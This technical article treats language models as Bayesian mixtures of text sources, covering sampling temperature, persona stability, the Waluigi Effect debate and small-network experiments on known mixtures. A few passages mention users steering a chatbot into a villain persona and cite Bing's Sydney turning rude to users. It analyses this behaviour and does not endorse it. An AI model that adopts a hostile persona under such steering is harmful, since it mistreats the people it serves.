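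An ideal predictor can therefore produce different characters in different replies to the same prompt without making an error. If two personas are equally probable after the prompt and each token gives an average of 0.1 nats of evidence between them, the first few sentences will usually show which one was sampled. Regenerating the reply samples a persona again, as in the game of twenty questions. A persona with a starting weight of one in a thousand should appear in about one run in a thousand.

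### Sampling temperature

These results assume that the program samples from the probabilities as they stand. Many programs adjust them first by a *temperature* $\tau$, replacing $P(x)$ with

$$q(x)\propto P(x)^{1/\tau}.$$

At $\tau=1$ nothing changes. Lower temperatures favour tokens that are already likely, and in the limit of zero, called greedy sampling, the program always takes the most probable token. The expected next weight becomes

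$$\rho_i\sum_x P_i(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{P(x)},$$

which differs from $\rho_i$ in general. A source gains on average if it favours the tokens that the adjustment makes more common. After heads, heads, tails, a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of heads from 0.63 to 0.74, and the expected next weight of A rises from 0.571 to 0.619. A temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.545.

Greedy sampling removes the randomness and can settle on the less probable source. Suppose A starts with a weight of 0.3. The blend gives heads a probability of 0.52, so the program picks heads, which raises A's weight to 0.46. It then picks heads on every later flip, and A's weight approaches 1, although B started out more than twice as likely. This happens whenever A's starting weight is above one quarter. At very high temperatures the flips are almost fair, and B's weight always approaches 1 instead.

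*Heads or Tails* (2025) analyses a related failure in a language model that simulates a coin. The model gives heads only a slightly higher probability than tails, but under greedy sampling it answers "Heads" to every prompt.

The greedy sequence isn't a good imitation of A either, since A would produce twenty heads in a row only about 1% of the time. If the bag also held a two-headed coin with a weight of one in a million, that coin's weight would exceed A's after about 62 heads. In text, a source that repeats itself is the equivalent of the two-headed coin. Nardo describes prompts such as "the dog and the dog and the dog", after which a model may loop indefinitely. A low temperature therefore makes a run more predictable without making the character more faithful.

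### Errors, short memory and other people's text

A trained network's probabilities also differ from the ideal ones, and these errors affect its later predictions because it conditions on its own output. Suppose a network overestimates the probability of heads by one percentage point on every flip but updates its weights correctly. After heads, heads, tails, the weight of A will become 0.727 if the next flip is heads and 0.308 if it is tails, so the error raises the expected next weight by $0.01\times(0.727-0.308)$, or about 0.004. The effect shrinks as the weight nears 0 or 1, because a single flip then hardly changes the weight. Runs still settle on one source, but an error of this kind changes how often they settle on each.

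The statistical literature supports a similar distinction. *Variational predictive resampling* (2026) replaces the exact predictor with an approximate one, and expects the final distribution to be close to the true posterior when the two predictors are close. *TabMGP* (2025) notes that even a prediction rule that violates the martingale property can converge to a well-defined limit. Convergence is therefore weak evidence of calibration. A better check is to compare the average prediction across many continuations with the prediction made before them. Falck and colleagues found that several language models fail this check. They call such a failure an "introspective hallucination" because the model's predictions have shifted on average with no new information.

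Feedback can be strong in practice. *RAG Collapse* (2026) measured it in a setting unrelated to personas, where a model answers questions from reference documents. When the experimenters replaced all the references with text that GPT-5.2 Chat had written itself, over ten rounds, the answers to 88.1% of questions about entities collapsed. Identical answers became more common and the vocabulary shrank. Collapse was just as frequent when they replaced the references gradually, and the rate was still 77.2% in a more realistic simulation with a search step. A likely reason is that the model treats its own earlier answers as independent sources that agree.

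A limited context also breaks the martingale property. Once a text is longer than the model's context window, the oldest tokens drop out, along with the evidence they provided. Nardo's example is a full window containing 311101011. The initial 3 counts heavily against a source that emits only 0s and 1s, but it will drop out next, so anyone who knows the window's length can predict that this source will gain weight. A window of $k$ tokens also limits the evidence for any source to roughly $kr$ nats, where $r$ is the evidence rate. At 0.1 nats per token, a window of 10,000 tokens still allows 1,000 nats, so the limit matters mainly when the window is short or the sources are very similar.

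In a conversation, the user writes part of the text. If the users' tokens followed the predictor's probabilities, the weights would remain martingales. But a user who wants a villain can push the weights in that direction by writing lines that people address to villains. If sources never switch, this is difficult after a long stretch in another character. A thousand tokens at 0.1 nats each add up to 100 nats of evidence for that character, and undoing this takes another thousand tokens of equally strong contrary evidence, or a few phrases that the original character would almost never prompt.

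### Sources that can switch

That resistance depends heavily on the assumption that a source never changes partway. Suppose there are two sources and, after each token, a small chance $\varepsilon$ that the other one takes over. If the active source has posterior weight $\rho$, its weight just before the next token is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\rho+\varepsilon(1-\rho)\le 1-\varepsilon.$$

However much text has come before, the log-odds at that point cannot exceed $\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is close to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* derives the optimal rule for an observer who has to decide which of two noisy sources is active. *Pupil diameter encodes the idiosyncratic, cognitive complexity of belief updating* writes it out in full. If $L$ is the log-odds after the latest token, the log-odds before the next one are

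$$\psi(L)=L+\ln\!\left(\tfrac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}+e^{-L}\right)-\ln\!\left(\tfrac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}+e^{L}\right).$$

When $L$ is near zero, the two logarithms nearly cancel and evidence accumulates as before. When $L$ is large, the last term cancels the first, leaving only the ceiling.

With $\varepsilon=0.001$, or one switch per thousand tokens on average, the ceiling on the log-odds is 6.9 nats, so about 70 tokens of contrary evidence at 0.1 nats each are enough to cancel the evidence from any amount of earlier text. Usually fewer are needed. If the earlier evidence also arrived at a steady 0.1 nats per token, the log-odds level off at 4.7 nats, below the ceiling. Once the evidence reverses, the possibility of a switch reduces them further, and the odds become even after about 39 tokens.

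| Chance of a switch per token | Ceiling on the log-odds (nats) | Contrary tokens needed from the ceiling, at most | Contrary tokens needed after steady evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 46 | 18 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 69 | 39 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 92 | 62 |
| 0 | none | no limit | as many as came before |

Making switches ten times rarer means the predictor needs only 23 more tokens of contrary text to drop a character. The important difference is between rare switches and none. A predictor that has learned that writers sometimes change voice, even once in 10,000 tokens, should drop a character within a paragraph of contrary text, however long the character has lasted.

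When the training text switches between sources, the weight $\rho$ of a source is no longer a martingale as the model writes alone. Its expected value moves towards one half by $\varepsilon(1-2\rho)$ per token. The text still takes on one character at a time, but the character changes about once every $1/\varepsilon$ tokens, as it did in the training text.

### The Waluigi argument

Cleo Nardo (2023) made the best-known argument that a model's characters are unstable. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* argues that a chatbot built to have some trait tends to end up as a character with the opposite one. The name comes from Nintendo's Luigi and his wicked counterpart Waluigi (*Waluigi Effect*, LessWrong reference page).

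Nardo's example is a prompt in which a character called Bob says he hates croissants. Bob may be sincere, or he may be a croissant lover hiding from a breakfast tyranny. The prompt fits both, so the model's predictions blend them. If Bob later says he loves croissants, that permanently rules out the sincere Bob, who would never say so. No remark rules out the pretender in the same way, because he can say anything the sincere Bob would say. Nardo concluded that pretenders are attractor states and that a long enough conversation will end with one.

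The post separately claims that describing a character makes its opposite easier to summon. Rules tend to appear near violations of them, a heroic character usually implies a villain, and once a prompt has specified a set of traits, reversing them takes little further description. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* (2023), by the pseudonymous fibonaccho, calls the claim about attractors the "Waluigi Collapse Conjecture" to distinguish it from this one. The claim about summoning concerns starting weights and could well be right. The martingale result applies directly to the collapse conjecture, which is about how those weights change afterwards.

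One reply to Nardo's post gives a minimal test. Suppose the sincere character is always polite, the pretender is polite or rude with equal probability, and each starts with a weight of 1/2. This has the same structure as Crutchfield's mixture of constant 1s and a fair coin. The chance that the model's next reply is rude starts at 1/4 and falls to 1/6, 1/10 and 1/18 after one, two and three polite replies. The chance of having seen a rude reply is 1/4 after one reply, 3/8 after two and 7/16 after three, and it approaches 1/2 without exceeding it.

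An irreversible event is not certain to happen eventually just because it has some chance of happening at every step. Here the chances shrink quickly enough that their total stays below one. In general, under calibrated sampling from sources that never switch, the chance of ending with a pretender cannot exceed the pretenders' combined starting weight. It can be lower, because a pretender who never slips is indistinguishable from a sincere character.

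The asymmetry that Nardo noticed is nonetheless real. Suppose a more careful pretender is rude only once in a hundred replies, and the two characters start at even odds. A polite reply then raises the sincere character's weight from 0.5 to 0.5025, and a rude one sends it to zero. Polite replies occur 99.5% of the time and rude ones 0.5%, so the average weight stays at 0.5. Nardo linked the asymmetry to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the usual name for the evidence rate. It is 0.01 nats per reply when the sincere character is active and infinite when the pretender is. But the divergence measures how fast each character can be recognised, which has no bearing on how often each one wins. In the discussion, Nardo conceded that "attractor" may be the wrong word for a weight that can jump to 100% but otherwise slowly shrinks.

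As evidence, the post cites transcripts of Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, which turned rude in some conversations and was never seen to turn polite again. Calibrated sampling predicts the same pattern, because a revealing remark rules out the sincere character. People collected these transcripts because the chatbot had misbehaved, so they are weak evidence of how often it did so. The conjecture implies that the share of all conversations that have turned rude climbs towards 100% as they get longer, whereas calibrated sampling implies that it levels off at the rude character's starting weight.

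### What would rescue the conjecture

Several responses proposed that forgetting causes the collapse. In one version, the model sees only the last ten replies, and a pretender who has been rude once stays rude. Ten polite replies lower the pretender's weight to its minimum of 1/1025, so every reply has at least a 1 in 2,050 chance of being rude. After the first rude reply, all later replies are rude, so collapse is certain. Nardo's *Remarks* contains a similar model with the same outcome.

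How long the model takes to turn rude depends on how often the pretender slips. With a window of a hundred replies, the chance falls to about 1 in $2.5\times10^{30}$ per reply, so the turn is certain eventually but has no practical importance. A pretender who slips once in a thousand replies keeps a weight of 0.27 even after a thousand polite ones, and with a window of that length the model turns rude after about another 3,700 replies on average. Nardo made a similar point in answering the original test, suggesting that training would already have removed pretenders who reveal themselves readily and left those who wait for a particular phrase. Forgetting may still be too slow to explain the observed cases. One commenter thought the reversals came sooner than the context window could account for, and another suspected that people had picked out the quick ones.

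A persistent prediction error would have a similar effect. If a network always gives a rude reply a probability of at least 1 in 10,000, however strong the evidence of sincerity, a rude reply will eventually occur, and the network will then treat it as a sign of a pretender. Changing the temperature can make the pretender more or less likely. In the example of polite and rude replies, greedy sampling never produces a rude one, while a temperature of 2 raises the share of runs that end with the pretender from 50% to about 85%.

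The most interesting objection is to the prior. One commenter asked why a model should give any weight to a character who stays sincere forever. If every character in the training text eventually changes, a calibrated model's characters should too. Others observed that in fiction, good characters turn out to be bad more often than the reverse. If good characters turn bad with probability 0.001 per token and bad ones reform with probability 0.0001, the character will be bad for about 91% of a long text that the model writes itself. The conjecture's conclusion would then hold, but because of how people write stories, not because a pretender can imitate a sincere character.

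## Where written text departs from the theorems

Documents begin and end, most of them are short, and their writers change their minds and quote each other. Each of these features violates an assumption of the ergodic decomposition or of de Finetti's theorem. But many results about ideal predictors still hold for written text, because they rest only on Bayes' rule.

### Beginnings and endings

"Dear Sir" belongs at the start of a letter and "Yours faithfully" at the end, so the statistics of letters depend on position and letters are not stationary. Without stationarity, a corpus is not guaranteed to split into ergodic components in exactly one way. The update rule for posterior weights, the martingale property and the $\ln(1/\pi_i)$ limit on the extra cumulative log loss from not knowing the source still hold, because they apply to any list of sources, whatever their statistics. A letter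 writer can be modeled as a source whose hidden states include the greeting and the signature.

Joining documents end to end brings the corpus closer to stationarity but removes the nonergodicity. Dębowski (2017) points out in *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?* that the frequencies in a single endless sequence of books almost surely describe an ergodic process. Similarly, if someone draws a new coin from the bag after every 1,000 flips, forever, every sequence has 60% heads in the long run, and there is only one component. A predictor should still infer the current coin from the latest flips, and thirty flips are usually enough to identify it. Tracking the source therefore improves prediction whenever the source lasts much longer than it takes to identify, even if the process is formally ergodic.

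### Short texts

A finite text provides limited evidence about its source. At 0.01 nats per token, a 60-token forum post typically shifts the odds between two writers by a factor of only 1.8, and a 1,000-token essay by a factor of about 22,000. The source is certain only if the text contains something that has zero probability under every other source, but the remaining doubt has little effect on prediction.

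De Finetti's theorem can fail outright for finite sequences, as it does for two flips that always come out opposite. Diaconis and Freedman worked out how badly it can fail in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). Take the first $k$ items of an exchangeable sequence of $n$ items, each with $c$ possible values. If $P_k$ is their distribution and $M_k$ is the closest mixture of independent draws, then

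$$\lVert P_k-M_k\rVert\le\min\left(\frac{2ck}{n},\ \frac{k(k-1)}{n}\right).$$

The distance on the left is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that $P_k$ and $M_k$ give to the same event, so it is at most 2.

Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, explain the result with an urn. Once we know how often each value occurs in the whole sequence, reading the sequence is like drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. Independent draws correspond to putting each ball back. With 50 heads and 50 tails in the urn, the chance that the first two balls are both heads is 0.2475 without replacement and 0.25 with it. The two opposite flips correspond to an urn with one ball of each kind, so $k=n=2$ and the bound is 1. The actual distance is also 1, since a fair coin gives probability one half to a pair of equal flips, which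 can't occur when both balls are drawn from this urn without replacement.

For words, $c$ is so large that the bound $2ck/n$ is useless. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a document of 10,000 words and a passage of ten, the bound is 100. The other bound is 0.009, so ten words from a shuffled document are almost exactly a mixture of independent draws. For a passage of 100 words, it rises to 0.99, which guarantees very little. The worst case for this bound is an urn in which every ball is different. Real documents repeat words, so the true error is probably smaller. *Relative entropy bounds for sampling with and without replacement* (2024) leaves open whether a bound proportional to $k/n$ must also grow with the vocabulary.

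### Authors who overlap, change and quote

Overlap between authors is the least troublesome of these departures. It makes evidence accumulate more slowly, but the theorems allow the sources in a mixture to be as similar as we like. Switches between authors partway through a text matter more, because a predictor that allows for even rare switches should abandon a character after about a paragraph of contrary text.

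A quotation changes the voice of a text, which usually changes back when the quotation ends. Suppose a columnist quotes 40 tokens from a politician, and each token favours the politician over the columnist by 0.5 nats. A predictor that allowed only one voice per document would multiply the odds that the politician is the author by $e^{20}$, or about 500 million. If the predictor instead models columnists as people who sometimes quote others, the opening quotation mark moves it into a hidden state that predicts another voice, and the 40 tokens become evidence about whom the columnist is quoting.

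### What a component of real text is

In Anthropic's presentation of the persona selection model, pretraining documents include books, news articles, pieces of code and forum conversations. These are formats, and a forum conversation has several authors. A component could as easily correspond to a file format, a genre or a website as to a person. Formats are probably also easier to learn than authors, since one HTML tag can identify a web page, while recognising its author may take thousands of tokens.

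This raises the question of what "persona" should mean. *Concrete Research Ideas on AI Personas* (Warncke, Riché and Tan, 2026) lists projects for studying how personas emerge in language models. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested a mathematical definition, under which personas are the distinct processes that generated the training text, wherever telling them apart improves prediction. Some automated processes would then be personas, and so would "Wikipedia article", although many people edit each article. Another participant liked this as a working definition but warned against equating the hidden variables behind a document with the attributes that shape a model's goals, beliefs and behaviour. The first commenter then narrowed the definition, because "persona" seemed too human a word for an automated weather station. The revised version covers only processes that are human-like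 or act as agents, and only those properties that we would count as part of a person's or fictional character's persona.

The mixture theory supports the broad definition, since any process with its own statistics can be a component. But people who worry about a model's behaviour usually mean something closer to the definition in *A case for model persona research*, where personas are "collections of correlated propensities". A persona in this sense can span several components. Spiteful people write product reviews, emails and comments on code, which may belong to three different components, and a network could represent the spite once for all of them. Evidence that a network has inferred a text's format is therefore not evidence that it has inferred a character.

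### Authors and characters

A novel or play usually has one author and many characters. For example, a play might have a polite butler and a rude guest, with whoever speaks a line also speaking the next one with probability 0.9. The play is the source, and the current speaker is a hidden state inside it. After a polite line, the next line is rude with probability 0.1, no matter how many lines the butler has spoken or how strongly the earlier text indicates that the source is this play.

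Suppose the corpus also contains monologues, half of them polite throughout and half rude, and that monologues and plays are equally common. After 20 polite lines, the posterior probability of a monologue is 0.88, and the probability that the next line is rude has fallen to 1.2%. A single rude line then rules out a monologue. If the corpus contains texts in which the speaker never changes, a long, consistent performance is evidence that the text is one of them.

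The current speaker in a play is a hidden state that changes from turn to turn, but a character's traits may last longer. A butler may stay polite for the whole play, for example. Traits that stay fixed throughout a document belong to the component, and the posterior weight of the right traits should grow as the theory predicts. If a character develops, the traits are hidden states too, and old evidence about them becomes less useful.

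A chat transcript resembles a play with two characters and a label before each turn. The assistant is one of the characters, and the simulated author is whoever would write such a transcript. The prediction that a persona becomes steadily more stable applies to the simulated author, and to the assistant only if similar characters in the training text keep their traits.

### Texts that keep revealing facts

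A novelist may mention on page 300 that the heroine has a sister, which remains true for the rest of the book. Dębowski studies processes that keep revealing such facts forever. A *probabilistic fact* is a random bit that is set before the text begins and that a reader can eventually infer from the text. For a book chosen at random from a library, it might be whether the book is about mathematics or palaeontology. A stationary process is nonergodic if and only if it has at least one such fact. Dębowski calls a process *strongly nonergodic* if it has infinitely many, all independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1.

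The simplest example is the Santa Fe process, in which each token is a pair

$$X_t=(K_t,\,Z_{K_t}),\qquad P(K_t=k)\propto k^{-\alpha},\quad \alpha>1.$$

The bits $Z_1, Z_2, \dots$ are the facts, and $K_t$ is the index of the fact given by token $t$. The token (7, 1) means that fact 7 has the value 1, and every later token about fact 7 repeats that value. A few facts come up very often, and most come up rarely. The number of distinct facts in a text of $n$ tokens grows in proportion to $n^{1/\alpha}$.

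With $\alpha=2$, a text contains about 13 distinct facts in its first 100 tokens, 138 in its first 10,000 and 1,380 in its first million. Each fact adds one bit (0.69 nats) to an ideal predictor's loss at its first mention and nothing afterwards.

| Tokens | Extra loss from unknown facts (nats) | Extra loss from 20 unknown continuous parameters (nats, leading term) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95 | 92 |
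| 1,000,000 | 960 | 138 |

No finite list of sources can reproduce this growth. With a million equally likely sources, the extra loss is at most 13.8 nats, enough for 20 facts. *A Refutation of Finite-State Language Models through Zipf’s Law for Factual Knowledge* (Dębowski, 2021) extends the argument to any generator with finitely many hidden states, since the information its past shares with its future cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of states. In the example, two successive stretches of 10,000 tokens share about 80 facts, so a hidden Markov model would need at least $2^{80}$ states.

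However, a predictor only has to check whether the text has already stated a fact, so it doesn't need a list. Dębowski (2025) notes in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* that the process is exchangeable when the numbers $K_t$ are independent draws. De Finetti's theorem then applies, but the hidden "coin" is an infinite string of bits. Every such string has prior weight zero, and its posterior weight stays zero. The text still determines individual facts, because the first mention of fact 7, for example, eliminates every string with the opposite value for that bit.

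If characters are like this, a model can infer a character's broad traits with certainty while unlimited details remain open. A model that writes the text itself can choose each detail at first mention and then keep to it, as in the game of twenty questions.

Facts also differ in whether they hold in one document or throughout the corpus. A network can learn corpus-wide facts during training and store them in its weights, but it has to infer the facts of a particular story from the context. For corpus-wide facts, the Santa Fe process predicts that the excess loss falls as a power of the amount of training text, with exponent $1-1/\alpha$. Dębowski reports that estimates from natural language imply an exponent of 0.2, while an influential measurement on language models gave about 0.095. The measured loss does fall roughly as a power law, but more slowly than the process predicts.

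The evidence that language is strongly nonergodic is limited. Dębowski (2017) proved that the number of facts in a text cannot grow much faster than the number of distinct word-like strings that a compression algorithm finds in it. In 35 plays by Shakespeare, the number of such strings grew roughly as a power of the length, but in a random shuffle of the same characters it did not. The number of strings gives only an upper limit on the number of facts, and Dębowski describes the inference from words to facts as weak.

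Facts may also change. *Multiperiodic Processes* (2023) considers a Santa Fe process whose facts occasionally flip. The process is then ergodic, but if the flips are rare enough, the information shared between past and future can still grow as a power of the length. An author whose opinions drift over decades therefore poses much the same prediction problem as one who never changes.

### Overconfidence in the wrong regime

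Even when the mixture theory fits perfectly, an ideal predictor can be confidently wrong. *The Need for an External Observer* (Corielli, 2026) demonstrates this with a small model. It builds on Corielli's earlier 2026 paper, *When is next-token prediction useful?*, which distinguishes three distributions. The first describes how people continue a text given the words so far and their circumstances, such as what they know and want. The second, the text-only distribution, averages the first over the circumstances that fit the text. The third is the one a network has learned, and training on text alone can at best make it equal to the second.

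In the model, one regime strictly alternates between 0 and 1, and the other is a fair coin. If the alternating regime has posterior weight $\pi$, the ideal predictor gives the alternating token a probability of $(1+\pi)/2$. Corielli lets the regime switch occasionally, but to simplify the arithmetic, this example assumes that it never does and that both regimes are equally common. After 0, 1, 0, 1, the posterior weight of the alternating regime is 8/9, because a coin alternates three times in a row with probability 1/8. The predictor therefore gives 0 a probability of 17/18, or 0.944, as the next token. If the coin is the active regime, the right probability is 0.5. The predictor's distribution has an entropy of 0.31 bits, whereas the coin's has 1 bit. Corielli calls the difference of 0.69 bits a *sufficiency gap* because the text is not sufficient to determine the regime, and more training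 would not close it.

The predictor is still calibrated on average over its training distribution. Of every 18 training texts that begin 0, 1, 0, 1, about 16 come from the alternating regime and two from the coin. The next token is 0 in all 16 and, on average, in one of the other two, which makes 17 out of 18, as predicted. The predictor is overconfident on the coin's texts and slightly underconfident on the alternating ones. Corielli accepts that confidence can be calibrated to textual patterns and still be miscalibrated to the world. Any observer with incomplete information is in this position, so the result alone is not evidence of a defect peculiar to language models.

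The reply is no longer convincing when people use the predictor on a different mix of texts than it was trained on. If 90% of their texts come from the coin, 0, 1, 0, 1 is followed by 0 only 74% of the time, but the predictor still gives 0 a probability of 94%. Satire that opens like a news report causes the same problem. The predictor will assign a high probability to the writer being a journalist, and how often this is wrong depends on how much satire its users supply.

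Raising the sampling temperature does not supply the missing information. At a temperature of 2, the probability of the alternating token falls from 0.944 to 0.805. This is closer to the true probability for the coin, but it raises the error rate on alternating texts from 5.6% to 19.5%.

An outside signal can help, such as a retrieved document or a human check. Suppose it indicates the correct regime with probability $\gamma$. When it points to the coin, the coin becomes the more probable regime only if

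$$\gamma>\pi.$$

After the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, a signal that is right 80% of the time still leaves the alternating regime with a weight of 0.67, while one that is right 95% of the time reduces it to 0.30. The predictor must also have learned what the signal means, or it may ignore or misread even a perfectly accurate one.

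## Small networks trained on known mixtures

Experimenters who build the sources themselves can calculate the ideal prediction at every position and measure how close a trained network comes to it. They can't do this for web text, because nobody knows its components or their prior weights.

### Two early experiments

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) tried to explain how language models pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. They trained small networks on a mixture of five hidden Markov models, which they called concepts. The training set, GINC, had about 10 million tokens in 1,000 documents, each generated from a single concept. A test prompt joined up to 64 short examples from one concept, and the network had to predict the most likely last token of a final, incomplete example.

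Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. It stayed flat if all the training documents came from one concept, and networks trained on random transitions between tokens also failed, so the ability to use the examples depended on the mixture. The networks also failed on prompts from five new concepts, so they could use a prompt to recognise a familiar source but not to learn an unfamiliar one.

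These prompts are unlike any training document, because each example breaks off and an unrelated one begins. Xie and colleagues proved that an ideal predictor still identifies the right concept $\theta^*$, given enough examples, if every rival $\theta$ satisfies

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\Vert\,\theta)>\varepsilon_\theta.$$

The left side is the expected evidence from the $k$ tokens of one example, and $\varepsilon_\theta$ bounds the misleading evidence from the unnatural join between examples. If each token gives 0.3 nats of evidence and the join adds at most 2 nats of misleading evidence, seven tokens per example are enough.

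The trained networks' inferences on such unusual prompts were far from ideal, despite low loss on ordinary documents. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 16-layer transformer and an LSTM (an older, recurrent type of network) had almost the same loss on new documents, 1.33 and 1.35. But on prompts with 64 examples of ten tokens each, the transformer was right 85% of the time and the LSTM 96%. Reordering the same four examples changed a smaller transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40%. Order should matter somewhat, since hidden states carry over from one example to the next, but probably not this much.

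*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) examined a transformer's internal activations. Its main data came from one source, Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. At each position a transformer holds a vector called the *residual stream*, to which every layer adds its output. Shai and colleagues calculated the ideal belief state for every possible input, then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the residual stream to the three probabilities in the belief. The ideal beliefs for Mess3 form a fractal inside a triangle, and the mapped activations reproduced it. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the map sent every input to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure alone did not produce the fractal.

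In their second process, the first two tokens are random bits and the third indicates whether they differ. Several of its 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next token. The full belief could be read linearly from all the layers together, but not from any single layer. Distances between the recovered beliefs closely matched distances between the true beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$), but poorly matched distances between next-token probabilities (0.31). $R^2$ is the share of the variation in one quantity that a fit to another reproduces, so 1 is a perfect match. The network was therefore storing information useful only for predicting later tokens. The result agrees with the theorem of Hu and colleagues that the vector entering the output layer need not contain the belief state.

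Shai and colleagues suggested treating different users of a language model as separate ergodic components, but each of their data sets had only one component.

### Predicting the loss at every position

Riechers and colleagues studied mixtures of several components, starting with coins. For coins A and B from the earlier bag, the ideal predictor's average loss is 0.673 nats on the first flip, 0.659 on the second and 0.649 on the third, and it approaches 0.587 as the coin's identity becomes clear. This kind of calculation gives the whole loss curve before any training. Riechers and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from two biased coins, and its loss converged to the predicted curve during training. For a network trained on a single coin, the curve was flat, as expected, since past flips then carry no information about future ones.

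They then trained five-layer transformers on bags of $N$ coins with evenly spaced biases and tested them on the fair coin. As in the earlier example with three coins, the ideal loss on the fair coin rises at first, and it rises more when the bag holds more coins. With a coin for every possible bias, the expected loss rises from 0.693 nats before the first flip to 0.765 after two flips, then starts to fall. The trained networks' loss rose and fell as predicted. This match is stronger evidence than a falling curve alone, because many crude methods improve with more context, but few would first get worse by the right amount. The result also confirms that a network's performance on one source depends on which other sources were in its training data.

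The excess loss of networks trained on large bags, averaged over all the coins, followed the $1/(2L)$ law for a continuum of sources, so the networks had evidently learned to estimate a coin's bias from its flips.

The match at early positions depended on starting each sequence with a special start token. Without it, neither the two-layer nor the five-layer transformers came close to the predicted loss on the fair coin at the first few positions. Riechers and colleagues suggest that attention needs a token to fall on when there is little earlier text, and that the start token helps the network treat the beginning of a sequence differently from the rest. The prior weights matter most at the first few positions, so a network can do well on average across a sequence and still have a poor prior.

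*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) reports similar results on other tasks with known answers, which a network cannot solve by memorising its training data. Small transformers matched the exact posterior distributions with errors of 0.0001 to 0.001 bits, while the errors of networks with similar capacity but no attention were orders of magnitude larger.

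These experiments measured how well networks predict sequences from an outside source. They did not test whether a network that writes its own sequence settles on one source as often as the martingale argument predicts.

### Mr. Wonka and Mr. Dursley

Riechers and colleagues also turned their example of Mr. Wonka and Mr. Dursley into a data set. Each sequence contains filler words such as "something" and "blah", and occasionally "Mr." followed by a name. The name is always Wonka in half of the sequences and always Dursley in the other half. An ideal predictor has a loss of $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats on the first name and zero on the names after it. Within 1,000 training steps, a two-layer transformer learned to make uncertain predictions for the first name and confident ones for later names.

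A transformer can do this with an *induction head*, an attention circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. At the second "Mr." it finds the first one and copies "Wonka". Riechers and colleagues argue that such circuits are useful because the training data are nonergodic. If every book were about Mr. Wonka, the network could store the name in its weights and would not need to copy it from earlier in the text.

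The copying circuit gives the same predictions as Bayes' rule on these data without comparing the two books. The predictions would differ on unfamiliar text. After "Mr. Smith", an induction head would predict "Smith" at the next "Mr.", but a network that only weighed Wonka against Dursley could only predict one of those two names. Similarly, a language model could keep using a character's catchphrase by copying it, without estimating who the character is.

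The evidence that this network contained induction heads is indirect. Its training loss had a bump that earlier research had linked to the formation of these circuits. But a recurrent network, which has no attention and so cannot contain an induction head, had a similar bump, and its final loss was nearly the same as this network's at every position. The bump probably marks when a network learns to use the earlier names, by whatever mechanism.

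### Two sources with the same tokens

In the Wonka data, a single token identifies the source. Ray and colleagues used two sources that are harder to tell apart, versions of Mess3 with different parameters but the same three tokens. Each training sequence consisted of a start token and 127 tokens from one source. The two sources were equally common, and the data did not label them.

Ray and colleagues fitted a linear map from a four-layer transformer's activations after the third layer to the six probabilities of the ideal belief. The map had an $R^2$ of about 0.985 on new sequences, and the mapped activations formed the two predicted cones.

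The same procedure gave an $R^2$ of 0.45 even for an untrained network, because random weights still pass on information about the latest tokens, which probably determine much of the belief within each source. Training removed about 97% of the remaining error. In every layer after the first, the map's error fell along with the excess loss, so the geometry developed as the predictions improved.

The $R^2$ covers all six probabilities together, so it doesn't separately measure how well the network tracks the active source, the part that matters for personas. Ray and colleagues got more direct evidence by counting how many dimensions the activations occupied, which doesn't rely on the fitted map. When they kept only contexts whose evidence strongly favoured one source, the activations occupied fewer dimensions, as expected if the cone of the other source has shrunk towards its tip. Keeping only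 late positions had a similar but noisier effect, because some long sequences remain ambiguous or even point to the wrong source.

The geometry was cleanest when the network started training with small weights. Ray and colleagues drew the initial weights from a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, below their software's default. They tentatively attribute the cleaner geometry to "rich" training, in which a network builds new internal features, as opposed to "lazy" training, in which it fits the data while its features barely change. Small initial weights favour rich training. If this explanation is right, the cones depend partly on the network's starting weights, and researchers can't assume that a large language model has them just because its training data are a mixture.

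### A planted variable in natural-looking text

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used training data closer to prose than sequences of three tokens. The teacher, the model that wrote this data, was Gemma-2-2B, a small base model from Google. Jerpelea selected eight unrelated directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of directions, of which only a few are active at a time. As the teacher wrote, a program secretly added one of the eight directions to its activations at each token, which slightly shifted its choice of words.

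The hidden variable was the number of the active direction, and its eight possible values formed a ring. At each token, the variable kept its value with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of the two neighbouring values, so it changed about once every 20 tokens. The corpus consisted of 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each. Jerpelea trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer, the student, on this text alone.

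To calculate the right answer, Jerpelea needed each token to depend only on the visible text and the current value of the variable. The program therefore recomputed the teacher's representation of the earlier text, without steering, at every step. An ideal observer can then run the teacher under each of the eight directions to get the next token's probability, and update its belief by Bayes' rule.

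The observer's best guess about the active direction was right 76.2% of the time. A linear readout from the student's best layer was right 57.7% of the time, where chance is 12.5%, and matched the observer's full belief with an $R^2$ of 0.49. This result is much weaker than for the two Mess3 sources, but the comparison is also harsher because the observer has the teacher's exact probabilities, while the student had to learn to predict the teacher's English from about 100 million tokens. Some of the gap therefore comes from the student being a worse language model than its teacher, and the rest from poor inference.

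As one of two controls, Jerpelea trained a student on text that the teacher wrote without steering. Its readout had a low $R^2$ but still identified the active direction more often than chance, because the eight directions are ordinary features of language that any student learns something about. Accuracy above chance is therefore not enough to show that a network has learned the planted variable.

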